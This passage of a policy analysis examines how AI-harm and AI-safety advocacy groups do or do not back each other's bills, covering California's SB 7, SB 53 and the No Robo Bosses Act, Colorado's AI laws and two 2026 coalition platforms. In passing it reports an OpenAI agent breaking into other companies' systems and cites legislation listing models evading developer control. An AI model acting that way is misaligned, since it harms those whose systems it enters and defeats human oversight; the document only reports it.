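Democrats then won the House, and on 19 November Trahan proposed rewriting the FRONTIER Act's preemption as a floor, so that it would override only state laws that protect people less than the federal act does. Both the groups that rejected the Great American AI Act in June and the September signatories had asked for a federal floor. But deciding which law protects people more is difficult. If a federal law required an annual audit and a state required faster incident reports but no audit, a developer could argue for years about whether the state's law was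 stronger.

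## Do they support each other's bills in US states?

Advocates on the two sides rarely support each other's state bills, at least in California, where the records are best. In 2025 some unions and privacy groups there backed a bill on advanced AI models, but no loss-of-control group registered support for a bill on automated firing. Backing another group's bill is a harder test of a coalition than opposing the federal ban, because it takes staff time and favours that a group could use for its own bills, whereas opposing the ban protected laws that each side already wanted.

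In California, legislative staff publish an analysis of each bill that lists the organisations for and against it, which makes a comparison possible. Legislators passed both bills in September 2025, so most of these organisations could have supported either one.

### A bill on firing and a bill on advanced models

SB 7, by Senator Jerry McNerney, covered software that helps employers manage workers. Suppose a warehouse uses a program to count how many parcels each worker packs, and the program recommends firing someone who has fallen behind. California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 7 (McNerney)* (2025) describes the bill as of that July. Under that version, the warehouse could not rely mainly on the program to fire the worker, and a person would have to investigate and find evidence to support the firing. The worker could then appeal within 30 days to someone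 who had no part in the decision and could reverse it.

Business groups argued that nobody needed an appeal if a human had already taken part in the decision. The bill's sponsors replied that the appeal was essential to prevent confirmation bias, in which the first reviewer looks only for signs that the software was right. The sponsors had the better argument, because reviewers tend to be poor at catching a machine's mistakes. But their opponents fairly pointed out that a small restaurant may have only one manager, so it would have to pay an outsider to hear the appeal.

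Legislators removed the appeal before they passed the bill. According to the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 7* (2025), the final version banned employers from relying "solely" on software to fire or discipline someone. An employer that relied on it "primarily" had to have a person review the output and gather any other relevant information, such as personnel files or peer reviews. The bill had no rule for cases where that information contradicted the software. Legislators also removed workers' right to sue and changed the penalty from $500 per violation to a flat $500.

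SB 53, by Senator Scott Wiener, covers developers that train a model with more than 10^26 calculations. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) calls the bill "a very light-touch approach". Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks, meaning the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. All covered developers must report serious incidents to the state within 15 days, or alert the authorities within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation.

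SB 53 mentions human oversight mostly as something that might fail. The dangers it lists include a model evading its developer's control, or carrying out a cyberattack or theft "with no meaningful human oversight". The largest developers must also explain how they manage the risk that a model they use internally gets around oversight. But a developer could comply without appointing anyone to supervise the model. Legislators also dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030, which would have let outsiders check what developers publish.

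Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 in late September 2025 and vetoed SB 7 two weeks later.

### Who backed which bill

The table compares the two official lists. The SB 53 list has 56 entries under support, but three are Encode under different names, so the table counts 54 supporters. It counts organisations that would have accepted an amended bill as opponents.

| | SB 7, on workplace decisions | SB 53, on advanced models | On both lists |
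|---|---|---|---|
| All supporters | 55 | 54 | 3 |
| Unions and union federations | 22 | 3 | 2 |
| Loss-of-control groups | 0 | At least 12 | 0 |
| Opponents | 68 | 9 | 6 |

The three organisations that supported both bills were the California Federation of Labor Unions, the service workers' union SEIU California, and TechEquity Action, which campaigns on how the technology industry affects workers and tenants.

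A few other present-harms groups supported SB 53 without appearing on the SB 7 list, including Oakland Privacy, which campaigns against surveillance, and the Center for AI and Digital Policy. The Center supported SB 53 although the bill contains no rules on discrimination and the Center had objected that spring when the drafters of Europe's Code of Practice made discrimination an optional risk.

No loss-of-control group did the same for SB 7. The Future of Life Institute, Redwood Research and the Center for Human-Compatible AI appear only on the SB 53 list. Encode's absence from the SB 7 list is the most surprising, because it began by campaigning against algorithms in bail decisions. SB 7 should also have appealed to people worried about gradual disempowerment, since it would have kept a human involved in one of the main ways employers exercise power over people.

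The opponents overlapped much more. Six of the nine organisations that opposed SB 53 or wanted it amended also opposed SB 7, including the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Chamber of Progress. These trade associations exist partly to follow every bill that might affect their members. The advocates have no equivalent body, so a company lobbyist may know more about the two campaigns as a whole than most of the people running them.

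### What the lists can and cannot show

The lists show who registered a position but not how hard anyone worked, so an organisation that sent one letter counts as much as one that spent months lobbying. The California Federation of Labor Unions also counts once, although it speaks for many unions, so the count of three shared supporters understates how many people they represent. Some of the safety organisations mainly do research and may rarely lobby on anything.

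A group's absence from a list of supporters is even harder to interpret. The same Assembly committee's *SB 947 (McNerney)* (2026), an analysis of a later version of SB 7, lists only five registered supporters. The list omits the federation that sponsored the bill, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (a digital-rights group) and TechEquity, although the committee quotes a letter of support from all three a page earlier. One missing name is therefore weak evidence that a group didn't support a bill, though a dozen missing names from the same side are somewhat stronger.

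### Why some groups supported both

TechEquity's argument for SB 7 helps explain why it might care about both bills. It had interviewed contract workers who label data, moderate content and train algorithms for technology companies. Automated systems managed many of these workers, and some said a system had denied them pay or judged their work inadequate. In TechEquity's view, the companies that build AI and the employers that misuse it are often part of the same business.

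The unions supported SB 7 because, they wrote, "machines are now managing, disciplining, and firing workers". They also raised discrimination, citing a 2024 survey in which 63% of Black workers and 52% of Latino workers reported automated management at work, compared with 35% of white workers.

Their reasons for supporting SB 53 are less clear, because the official analysis includes only one supporter's argument, Anthropic's. The company wrote that the bill would "formalize practices" that it and other leading developers already followed, and would stop competitors from cutting back on safety to get ahead. That's a good reason for Anthropic to support the bill, but it would matter little to a warehouse worker.

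SB 53 also offered the unions some benefits. It protects certain employees who report catastrophic risks or breaches of the law. It also creates a group to plan CalCompute, a public computing service for researchers, and reserves three of the group's 14 seats for labour organisations. Economic Security California Action, one of the bill's three sponsors, described CalCompute before the safety rules in its statement welcoming the vote, *California Assembly Passes SB 53* (2025). Encode (2025) did the same in a joint letter to legislators. SB 7 had nothing comparable for loss-of-control groups, and its sponsors may never have asked those groups for help.

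### Why others may have stayed out

Organisations seldom explain why they didn't support a bill, so the possible reasons are mostly guesses. Limited staff is probably the most ordinary. Legislators amended SB 53 on 5 September 2025 and held a hearing six days later. The committee warned that some advocates might not have had time to update their positions. A group with one person in Sacramento would struggle to read every new draft of both its own bill and another group's in a week.

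Doubt about the threat from advanced models may also have mattered. *Automated Decision Systems and Frontier Models* (2025), the committee's background paper for a hearing that May, called the risks of automated decisions "concrete, common" and those of advanced models "speculative and remote" for the moment, though possibly catastrophic or existential. A group whose members have already lost jobs or benefits could accept that assessment and still put the concrete risks first. Describing the risks of advanced models as remote has become much harder to defend since an OpenAI agent broke into other companies' systems in July 2026.

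A sponsor may also worry that new allies will bring new demands. SB 7 lost the rights to appeal, to correct data and to sue as it moved through the legislature, and adding a clause about advanced AI would have given opponents something else to attack. But groups can support a bill without asking for changes, as the unions apparently did with SB 53.

### SB 1047 and New York's RAISE Act

Worries about open models were clearest in 2024, in the debate over SB 1047, Wiener's first bill on advanced AI. It would have required developers of the largest models to be able to fully shut down any model still under their control. That requirement was much closer to a human oversight mandate than anything in SB 53, and it resembled the "stop" button in Europe's AI Act.

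The actors' union SAG-AFTRA urged Newsom to sign SB 1047. But Mozilla, whose foundation had helped lead the April 2023 brief on Europe's AI Act, wrote to Wiener with concerns about openly available models. Anyone can download and change such a model, so its developer may be unable to control what others do with it. Strict duties might lead developers to stop releasing their models, which would leave researchers and small firms more dependent on a few large companies. Present-harms advocates often object to that concentration of power.

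Newsom vetoed the bill. Wiener told the committee at a later hearing, recorded by CalMatters, that the governor had accepted that the risks were real. After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts for advice, and SB 53 followed their report. Some of the objections to the vetoed bill were raised again. The business groups that wanted SB 53 amended asked legislators to make clear that a developer isn't responsible for a model that unrelated people have substantially modified.

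New York's legislature passed a similar bill, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, in June 2025. According to the committee's analysis of SB 53, both bills require developers to publish or maintain safety plans and report serious incidents, and they define the dangers in much the same way. New York's bill gave developers 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days under SB 53, and allowed penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed an amended version that December. Like SB 53, it focuses on what developers plan and report, and doesn't require a named person to supervise a model.

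Individual politicians seem to support both kinds of bill more easily than organisations do. Hochul had also signed New York's rule on human review of benefit decisions. Alex Bores, who sponsored the RAISE Act in the New York Assembly, and Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the California committee, both signed the 2024 letter from state legislators, published by the IAPP, that called for human oversight of important decisions. Wiener voted for SB 7. *The California tech bills passed in session's final hours* (2026) reports that legislators this year passed two more bills after SB 53, by Bauer-Kahan and McNerney, so McNerney, the senator behind the law on automated firing, now works on advanced models as well.

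Politicians need to persuade voters with different worries, and they lose little by voting for both bills on the same day. Advocacy groups, however, depend on funders and members who usually got involved because of one worry.

### The No Robo Bosses Act

Newsom vetoed SB 7 mainly because he thought its notices to workers were too broad, objected to its limits on using customer ratings, and wanted to see first how well California's new privacy rules worked.

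Those rules start on 1 January 2027. Zweifel-Keegan explains that a business that lets software make significant decisions by itself must tell people beforehand what part a human plays and how the business would decide if they opted out. But the rules don't cover decisions with enough human involvement, so the warehouse could avoid them by having a qualified manager review each recommendation, even if the manager almost always agreed. A state agency rather than the legislature wrote the rules, so they have no list of supporters like the ones for SB 7 and SB 53.

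McNerney tried again in 2026 with SB 947, the No Robo Bosses Act. It dropped the notices before use and the limits on customer ratings, but the June version was stronger than SB 7 on human review. A reviewer would have to investigate independently whenever an employer relied primarily on software to fire or discipline someone. If the reviewer couldn't corroborate the output, or found it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer couldn't use it, which at least on paper resolves the question SB 7 had left open.

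The rule also has drawbacks. Business groups had objected to SB 7 partly because software can detect a worker without protective equipment when no supervisor is watching. Under a strict corroboration rule, the employer might struggle to discipline that worker even if the software was right. Employers can also exploit a loophole by claiming that they relied on the software only a little. And a union contract can waive the rules if it protects workers from management by algorithm in some other way.

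The bill passed the Assembly by 53 votes to 14 and the Senate by 28 to 10, according to the Office of Senator Jerry McNerney. Newsom signed it on 30 September 2026 (Hale, 2026, *California Governor Gavin Newsom signs 'No Robo Bosses Act'*). The law's definition of an employer includes state and local government, so a Californian benefits agency has to follow the law when it fires a case handler, but not when it refuses a claim.

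California unions won most of the AI bills they wanted without much visible help from loss-of-control groups. Johnson (2026), in *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded*, reports that labour leaders wanted Newsom to sign nine AI bills and told him his decisions would affect their support if he ran for president. He signed seven and vetoed two that would have protected health care workers. Lorena Gonzalez, president of the state labour federation, said unions still had work to do to "demand human oversight" of AI in health care.

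Safety groups mostly lack this kind of influence. AI researchers can write a letter persuading a governor that a danger is real, but unions can also offer him votes and volunteers. Loss-of-control groups therefore had a selfish reason to support SB 7, because the unions might have fought harder for the next bill on advanced models in return.

### Colorado kept the human review

Colorado's first AI law, SB 24-205, passed in 2024 and was broader than SB 7, covering housing, health care, education and lending as well as jobs. It required developers and the organisations that used their systems to take reasonable care to avoid discrimination. The organisations using the systems also had to assess the systems' effects and run risk management programmes. People could appeal adverse decisions, and a human had to review the appeal if that was technically feasible.

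None of this took effect. Legislators couldn't agree on amendments in 2025, so they moved the starting date from February to June 2026, according to McDermott's *Colorado AI bill signed after predecessor's enforcement blocked*. xAI sued in April. EPIC reports that the company claimed violations of free speech and equal protection, and objected particularly to the rules on discrimination. The Justice Department then asked to join the case. A federal magistrate judge froze the law at the parties' request, as LawFuel reports, and legislators rushed to replace it with Senate Bill 26-189. The House approved the replacement 57 to 6 and the Senate 34 to 1.

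Robert Rodriguez, who sponsored both laws, seemed to accept that he had asked for a lot in 2024. "I was maybe a little bit ahead of my time," he says in CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* (2026).

The new law kept human review but dropped the duty to avoid discrimination, the risk programmes, the impact assessments and the reports to the attorney general. Human review probably survived partly because xAI's lawsuit was aimed mainly at the discrimination rules, and partly because companies find review easier to accept when they only have to provide it after a complaint. This is a poor exchange for present-harms advocates, because a rejected job applicant can ask a person to look again, but no one has to check whether the software rejects Black applicants more often than white ones.

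Companies are still trying to delay the new law. In October 2026 the U.S. Chamber of Commerce responded to the attorney general's draft rules by asking for at least twelve months after the final rules before any duties apply (Crenshaw, 2026, *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*). If that isn't possible, the Chamber would accept a grace period or a phased start, with the most important duties first. It names human review as one of those duties, which suggests that business groups can accept it more easily than much of the rest of the law.

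No group focused on loss of control joined EPIC, the Consumer Federation of America and Fairplay when they asked for stronger rules that month. Such groups could have joined fairly easily, because the legislature had already passed the law and the remaining debate was about details such as what a reviewer must do.

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) warned in May that xAI's lawsuit could delay the new law's start in January, but McDonald Hopkins' *Colorado AI Act* said the replacement would probably make the case irrelevant. Enforcement may be gentle at first, since the attorney general has said he will concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjust. Individuals can't sue, so a job applicant who gets a careless review in January may find that nobody does anything about it.

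## Does a shared agenda weaken what either side asks for?

A shared agenda tends to make groups' demands vaguer, but there is little evidence that it makes them drop their specific demands elsewhere. In the US, present-harms advocates launched a large coalition platform in 2025, and loss-of-control advocates convened another in 2026. Neither platform includes a right to appeal when an AI system refuses someone benefits, and neither mentions discrimination. But some of the groups behind them have kept asking for specific rules in separate letters.

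### How a demand gets lost

Suppose a civil-rights group that wants human review of refused benefit claims teams up with a safety group that wants an off-switch for advanced AI. The civil-rights group could lose out in at least five ways, and most of them could also happen to the safety group:

- Vague wording: the two groups call for "meaningful human control", and the agency satisfies them by having someone sign each refusal. The test is whether an organisation could accept the wording without changing anything.
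- A dropped demand: the joint text includes the off-switch and leaves out the review. A gap alone doesn't prove this, because perhaps nobody asked for the review. Earlier drafts or participants' accounts would settle it.
- A separate deal: Congress offers safety rules in return for ending state review laws, and the safety group accepts. Its public position on the final bill would show this.
- Off-putting partners: members leave the civil-rights group because of who else signed. Resignations, lost donations or a public split would be evidence.
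- Diverted time: the group's only technology lawyer spends the spring on advanced AI and misses the deadline to comment on a benefits rule. Staff records would show this, or a fall in the number of comments the group files.

### Agreeing on a rule but not on the reasons

The main theory of how to avoid these losses comes from constitutional law. In *Incompletely Theorized Agreements*, Sunstein (1995) describes how people in legal disputes agree on a result and on fairly narrow reasons for it, without settling their deeper principles. When they disagree about something abstract, they move to something more specific.

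A due-process advocate and someone worried about gradual disempowerment may never agree on why machines shouldn't decide benefit claims. But they can agree that a reviewer must read the claimant's evidence before confirming a refusal, because someone who hasn't read it can't tell whether the refusal is right. That reason is enough to justify the rule, so neither has to accept the other's view of dignity or the future of the state.

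People can also agree on an abstract phrase, such as "freedom of speech", and disagree about what it requires. Sunstein (2007), in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements in Constitutional Law*, considers this kind of agreement crucial to writing constitutions. It is riskier for a campaign, because courts can spend decades working out what a constitutional phrase means but will never interpret a coalition's call for "human control". If legislators copy the phrase into a law without defining it, the agency that has to comply will probably interpret it first.

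Stix and Maas (2021) applied Sunstein's idea to AI policy in *Bridging the Gap*. They wanted people working on near-term problems to cooperate with those working on long-term ones on particular policies, despite their underlying disagreements. In their summary for *The State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 4)* (2021), they call it urgent to address or bypass "unnecessary fragmentation" in the field.

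They also acknowledged the limits of an incompletely theorized agreement. It is a stopgap, best suited to cases where action is urgent and agreement on principles isn't close, so someone who doesn't think AI policy is urgent has less reason to accept one. If the wording is sloppy, the agreement may not reflect any shared policy at all. Their example is "AI developers should ensure responsible AI development", which any developer could sign.

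### When the reasons start to matter

The obvious objection is that such an agreement lasts only until a case forces people to choose between their reasons. Suppose both sides win a law that guarantees "meaningful human review" of benefit decisions, and a regulator then has to define it. If the purpose is to correct mistakes, checking one refusal in ten and fixing the system might be enough. If it is to give people a hearing, every claimant who wants a reviewer should get one. If it is to keep the state dependent on people, staff should decide some claims from scratch, even if the AI would decide them just as well. Groups that supported the same clause would then give the regulator conflicting advice.

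The original agreement was still worth making, because without it there would be no review to argue about. Careful drafting can also settle some of these questions in advance, but the problem returns whenever circumstances change. For example, an agency with a very accurate system might ask for an exemption, and advocates who cared only about errors could reasonably support it.

The dispute over Colorado's 2024 AI law raised a harder choice. The Justice Department joined xAI's lawsuit against the law, arguing that it violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection because it required companies to guard against unintended discriminatory effects but let them discriminate in some ways to promote diversity. Harmeet Dhillon, the department's head of civil rights, said it was illegal to make AI companies "infect their products with woke DEI ideology" (CleanTechnica, 2026).

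A conservative and a civil-rights lawyer can both want a human to review a refused loan. They may well disagree about whether a law may require companies to prevent unintentional discrimination, which was the issue in the lawsuit. Colorado's legislators ended up keeping human review and dropping the duty to avoid discrimination. No loss-of-control group caused that outcome, but it suggests that this duty would be the hardest demand for a politically broad coalition to keep.

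### How researchers treat the other side

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe four ways in which AI ethics and AI safety researchers deal with the divide between them. To see how common each one is, they collected 1,775 ethics papers from two conferences and 1,780 safety papers from an earlier dataset, research labs and individual researchers. A language model scored each paper from 1 to 4 on how directly it engages with the other field and on how far it combines the two fields' concerns. They treated a score of 1 or 2 as low.

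| Mode | What it involves | Engages | Combines | Ethics papers | Safety papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radical confrontation | Trying to discredit the other side | High | Low | 1.5% | 0.3% |
| Disengagement | Leaving the other side's arguments alone | Low | Low | 96% | 95% |
| Compartmentalized coexistence | Working side by side without discussing differences | Low | High | 1.4% | 2.7% |
| Critical bridging | Working together while stating the disagreements openly | High | High | 1.2% | 2.1% |

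Most political coalitions use something like compartmentalized coexistence, in which one group handles fairness and the other handles loss of control. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh accept that this can build broad alliances and present a united front to regulators. But neither group may address problems that belong to both fields, and one side may mention the other's concerns as cover without changing its own priorities. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh prefer critical bridging, but they argue for it only on shared research problems, not for merging the two communities or having them adopt the same philosophy.

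One of their results looks a little like dilution. Papers in the three rarer modes, which discuss both fields, mention discrimination and related harms as a risk more often than disengaged papers do (42–50% compared with 35%), but they less often propose ways to measure or reduce unfairness (18–25% compared with 30%). These differences were not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests, and papers about the relationship between two fields may contain fewer technical methods of any kind.

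Among papers that practise critical bridging, 13 of the 38 safety papers and only one of the 21 ethics papers discuss the need for public oversight with knowledge and enforceable authority. Safety researchers therefore seem more willing than ethics researchers to treat oversight as common ground.

The 95.4% figure for disengagement across both fields is weaker evidence of hostility or indifference than it seems. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe disengagement as a deliberate refusal to engage, but the scoring also counts papers that had no reason to mention the other field, such as one about faulty sensor data. The scores were also hard to assign. When the researchers checked 272 papers by hand, their agreement with the model was only fair to moderate at first, and improved after they read the model's reasons and changed some of their own scores.

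They also left out the problems where the two fields' goals might directly conflict. They acknowledge that confrontation or separation could be better when bridging "might dilute meaningful AI governance". So their paper supports cooperation on shared problems, but it doesn't show whether a civil-rights group should sign a particular declaration.

### Two platforms, clause by clause

In January 2026 the Future of Life Institute gathered about 90 political, religious and community leaders in New Orleans to agree on principles for AI, which it published in March as *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026). The People's AI Action Plan came from the side focused on present harms. The AI Now Institute and more than 90 other organisations launched it in July 2025 to oppose President Trump's AI Action Plan, which they thought the industry had written for itself.

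| | Pro-Human AI Declaration | Launch statement of the People's AI Action Plan |
|---|---|---|
| Human control | People should have the "authority and capacity" to understand and override AI; powerful systems need an off-switch | Workers, parents and affected communities should drive decisions about where and how institutions use AI, and whether some technologies are never used |
| Discrimination | No clause | Not named, though it mentions equality and rights violations in policing and immigration |
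| Appeal against a decision | No clause | No clause |
| Superintelligence | Banned until scientists broadly agree that it can be safe and the public strongly supports it | Not mentioned |

Some of the Declaration's 33 principles would help a benefits claimant. People could correct the data that companies hold about them, and should be able to find out why an AI system caused harm and who is responsible. An agency couldn't use AI to escape legal liability. A claimant could therefore fix a wrong income figure or perhaps sue, but couldn't simply ask a person to review the refusal.

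Its principles on human control are also vaguer than they first appear. The word "capacity" is useful, since overseers often have the authority to overrule a machine but no practical ability to do it. But the opening principle lets humans "choose how and whether to delegate decisions" without specifying which humans. The head of a benefits agency could delegate every claim, and the claimants would have no say. Another principle requires democratic support for decisions about AI's role in transforming work and civic life. That addresses gradual disempowerment, but it doesn't identify who would measure the change or stop it.

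The People's AI Action Plan gives claimants more influence before the agency adopts a system and less afterwards. Affected communities could reject the benefits tool altogether, which goes further than any right to review. If they accepted it, the launch statement wouldn't guarantee them a human overseer. The statement leaves the "concrete pathways" to the endorsing organisations, which work on issues ranging from immigration to climate change.

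Present-harms groups wrote their plan without any group that works mainly on loss of control, and they still didn't mention discrimination or appeals. Much of the vagueness therefore probably comes from the size of these coalitions rather than from who is in them, since ninety organisations struggle to agree on details even when most of them are on the same side.

### What the Declaration leaves out

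The Future of Life Institute can draft specific demands. Its superintelligence clause sets two conditions for lifting the ban, and another clause would make some executives face criminal charges. It also wrote a letter with Encode that proposed three US policies on "Both Present Harms and Emerging Threats". So an inability to draft specific demands doesn't explain why the discrimination clause is missing.

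The organisers may have wanted near-unanimity. Nguyen (2026) reports in *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance* that 94% of attendees approved even the least popular position in the Declaration, which means about five of the 90 people objected. More than five of the conservatives present might well have opposed a clause on unintended discrimination. But Nguyen reports no argument about such a clause, and the list of attendees is private, so outsiders can't tell whether anyone proposed one.

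Emilia Javorsky of the Future of Life Institute told Nguyen that people at the meeting kept saying "We will not have the luxury of debating all of those other issues" unless people get AI right first. Participants meant this as a reason to set aside their political disagreements. A civil-rights group could hear it as a request to wait, which is what critics of extinction warnings fear.

A discrimination clause would probably not have made the Declaration unpopular with voters, so public opinion doesn't seem to explain the omission. The Leadership Conference's poll found 75% support for making companies prove that their AI doesn't discriminate. In the Future of Life Institute's poll of about 1,000 likely voters, 69% wanted to prohibit superintelligence until someone proves it safe. The questions differ, and each organisation had a stake in its own result.

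Groups could also endorse the Declaration with reservations. In a comment published with *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*, the Project Liberty Institute supported its vision but wrote that some provisions, including those on liability, "will need elaboration". The preface to the Future of Life Institute's edition (2026) allows for this, since signatories agree only "with the spirit" of the principles. This makes the Declaration easier to sign, but also harder to use against a signatory who later supports a weak law.

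### Who signed which

Ten organisations appear on both lists, including the American Federation of Teachers (AFT), Public Citizen, TechEquity, the Demand Progress Education Fund and the Tech Oversight Project. TechEquity had also supported SB 7 and SB 53 in California.

The AI Now Institute, Timnit Gebru's Distributed AI Research Institute, EPIC, Data & Society, Color Of Change and the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law appear only on the People's AI Action Plan's list. The Future of Life Institute, Control AI, Pause AI, Encode and the Alliance for Secure AI appear only on the Declaration's list. The Center for AI and Digital Policy is also only on the Declaration's list, despite its earlier objections to Europe's draft Code of Practice.

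The Leadership Conference, the NAACP, the ACLU and Access Now are on neither list, though that doesn't prove they rejected either platform. The People's AI Action Plan has gained members since its launch, and Civic Tech Field Guide's *People's AI Action Plan* now counts more than 130. The Declaration's list of around 300 organisations is a poor guide to political influence, since it includes a travel agency, an audiobook narrators' association and several duplicates.

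Individuals joined with the other side more easily. Meredith Whittaker, who co-founded the AI Now Institute and now leads the Signal Foundation, endorsed the Declaration alongside loss-of-control researchers such as Yoshua Bengio and David Krueger.

### Working with Steve Bannon

The most controversial endorsement came from Steve Bannon, who was President Trump's chief strategist and now hosts the right-wing podcast War Room. The Future of Life Institute considers the range of endorsers an achievement. Ben Cumming, its head of communications, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that no other issue had Bannon, Ralph Nader, Glenn Beck and Bernie Sanders "fighting for the same thing".

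Randi Weingarten, the president of the AFT, told Nguyen that her union could raise child safety alone, but that lawmakers would be more nervous if it joined with other unions, churches and some of its political opponents. Her argument makes sense for a goal that both parties already share. It works less well for discrimination, where adding opponents to the coalition could mean dropping the demand.

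The large civil-rights groups don't appear to have said publicly what they think of working with Bannon. The AI Now Institute has at least considered the split on the right. In its roadmap for campaigners, it contrasts populist rhetoric with the Trump administration's closeness to technology and financial elites, and looks for ways to "drive a wedge through this hypocrisy". A group can use that split without signing anything alongside Bannon.

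Spitfire News raised a more specific worry after attending a New York meeting of Humans First, a campaign group that the Center for AI Safety originally incubated. Its organisers came from both left and right and included Joe Allen, a former correspondent on Bannon's podcast. Nearly everyone in the audience raised a hand when asked if they were concerned about mass surveillance. But the group also supported a Florida bill to require parents' permission for children to use companion chatbots, and critics fear such laws lead companies to check everyone's identity documents.

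Left-wing supporters can help pass a law and then have little say in how officials enforce it, and this could happen with human oversight laws. A Justice Department that attacks rules against unintended discrimination could vigorously enforce a duty to provide human review for people it sympathises with and ignore everyone else. Civil-rights groups could reduce that risk by insisting that individuals be able to sue, but business groups would resist, and Colorado's new law doesn't allow such lawsuits.

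Humans First was only briefly an alliance of left and right. A month after its New York meeting in March 2026, it rebranded as a group of "grassroots conservatives" who wanted an America First AI policy, according to the Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA*. Its new leader was Amy Kremer, a Tea Party activist who had helped organise the rally in Washington on 6 January 2021.

The group, chaired by Kremer, also led a letter asking Trump to require safety tests for the most advanced models. Bannon signed it, as did Jason Van Beek of the Future of Life Institute and Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI. The Decoder's *MAGA-aligned groups want government oversight of frontier AI models* lists cyberattacks, biological weapons and threats to elections among the dangers in the letter, but not discrimination.

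This was a success for safety advocates, who got some of Trump's own supporters to ask for mandatory testing. A civil-rights group could reasonably conclude that the alliance kept the safety demand, gave up its left-wing identity and never took up discrimination. But Humans First was always an alliance between left and right, not between present-harms and loss-of-control advocates, so its rebranding doesn't show that an alliance between those advocates must fail.

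Safety advocates also risk losing allies. The Philadelphia Inquirer notes that their new allies don't necessarily share their most extreme fears. People who joined because they worry about children using chatbots may leave once a law protects children, long before anyone has secured a way to stop a dangerous model.

### What each side has lost so far

The table separates losses that have happened from those that advocates only have reason to fear.

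| | Present-harms advocates | Loss-of-control advocates |
|---|---|---|
| Vague wording | Documented in both platforms | Documented on human control, but the superintelligence clause is fairly specific |
| Dropped demands | Discrimination and appeals are missing from the Declaration, but the reason is unknown | Joint letters in 2023 and 2025 left out extinction and AI escaping control |
| A separate deal | Feared, especially over preemption | Feared, but no offer so far has tested it |
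| Off-putting partners | The Humans First experiment ended, but no civil-rights group has reported losing members | Allies with different priorities, but no documented split with them over those priorities |
| Diverted time | Feared | Feared |

The omissions have hurt loss-of-control advocates less, because they seem to have left out their boldest claims by choice and soon made them elsewhere. The Future of Life Institute published its own detailed demands on the EU AI Act three months after the joint brief of April 2023. By September 2026, safety groups had persuaded several consumer groups to endorse a warning about existential risk. The main safety groups have not endorsed a detailed demand on discrimination in any comparable joint text.

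Money makes this imbalance worse. In *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human*, Hardin (2026) announced that the Future of Life Institute would spend up to $8 million on Protect What's Human, an advertising campaign in five states. If voters and legislators mostly hear the campaign's version of the agenda, a demand missing from it could get less attention even if civil-rights groups keep making it.

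But signing the Declaration didn't stop Public Citizen from asking for more. It signed the Leadership Conference's letter on discrimination four months later and the safety groups' letter to the Senate in September. A group with enough staff can evidently support a broad platform and still make its own specific demands, though a smaller one may have to choose.

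## What could an oversight law that both sides support contain?

A law that both sides support could guarantee overseers enough time, training and authority, and make organisations prove that a person can overrule or stop their systems. It could also require logs, incident reports and a public register. Most of these provisions already exist in some law or recent bill. But nobody seems to have proposed a law that makes organisations publish how often their staff overrule AI, or keep enough people who can do the work without AI. The two sides would also have to agree how reviewers should divide their time between individual appeals and checks on the whole system.

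### Laws and bills that combine individual and wider checks

The European Union's Platform Work Directive comes closest to such a law. It covers people who get work through apps, such as couriers and drivers. If a delivery app's software flags a courier for fraud, only a human may decide to suspend or close the courier's account. The platform must give written reasons by the day the decision takes effect. The courier can discuss those reasons with a trained contact person and ask for a review, which the platform must answer in writing within two weeks. If the decision infringed the courier's rights, the platform must correct it, or pay compensation if it can't.

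Platforms must also evaluate, at least every two years, how their automated decisions affect workers overall, including whether the decisions treat workers equally. Workers' representatives must take part. Each platform needs enough staff for this, with the authority to override the software, and it can't dismiss or discipline them for doing that job. If the staff find a high risk of discrimination, the platform must take steps to prevent it, which may mean changing or dropping the system.

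A benefits agency could work under much the same rules, with claimants' groups in place of unions. But the rules have gaps. Two years is a long time between evaluations of software that a company may update every week. The evaluation covers how automated decisions affect workers but not how much of a platform's management is automated, so it is only partly aggregate oversight. Platforms must share the results with workers' representatives, and with workers and regulators who ask, but they don't have to publish them.

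Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. On that day the Commission was still urging them to do so "swiftly, fully and effectively", according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* (2026).

In December 2025, the European Parliament voted 451 to 45, with 153 abstentions, to ask the Commission for a law on management by algorithm that covers all workers, according to the European Parliament's *Digitalisation, artificial intelligence and algorithmic management in the workplace* (2025). In the resolution, the European Parliament (2025) insists that human oversight must not be "merely a formalistic exercise" and complains that policymakers lack data on how widely employers use these systems and which workers they affect.

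The Commission hoped to adopt its proposal for a Quality Jobs Act in early December 2026. In *Algorithmic Bosses Need Workers at the Negotiating Table*, Aloisi and De Stefano (2026) want the Act to include a right to independent human review and a duty to suspend harmful systems. The review would mostly help individuals, but loss-of-control advocates could easily support the duty to suspend.

The most complete proposal comes from Australia, where Kate Chaney, an independent MP, introduced a bill on the federal government's automated decisions in September 2026. In the policy paper behind it, *Fairer and Faster Government Decisions*, Chaney (2026) calls for a risk assessment before an agency uses a system and a public register of all such systems. For high-risk uses, an official would be accountable for the system, and a person would check its decisions and be able to override them. People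 could get a quick review inside the agency and another outside it, and an independent body such as the ombudsman would check that agencies follow the rules. But the government has not committed to introducing such safeguards, according to The Medical Republic's *No more Robodebt*, and a bill like this rarely passes without government support.

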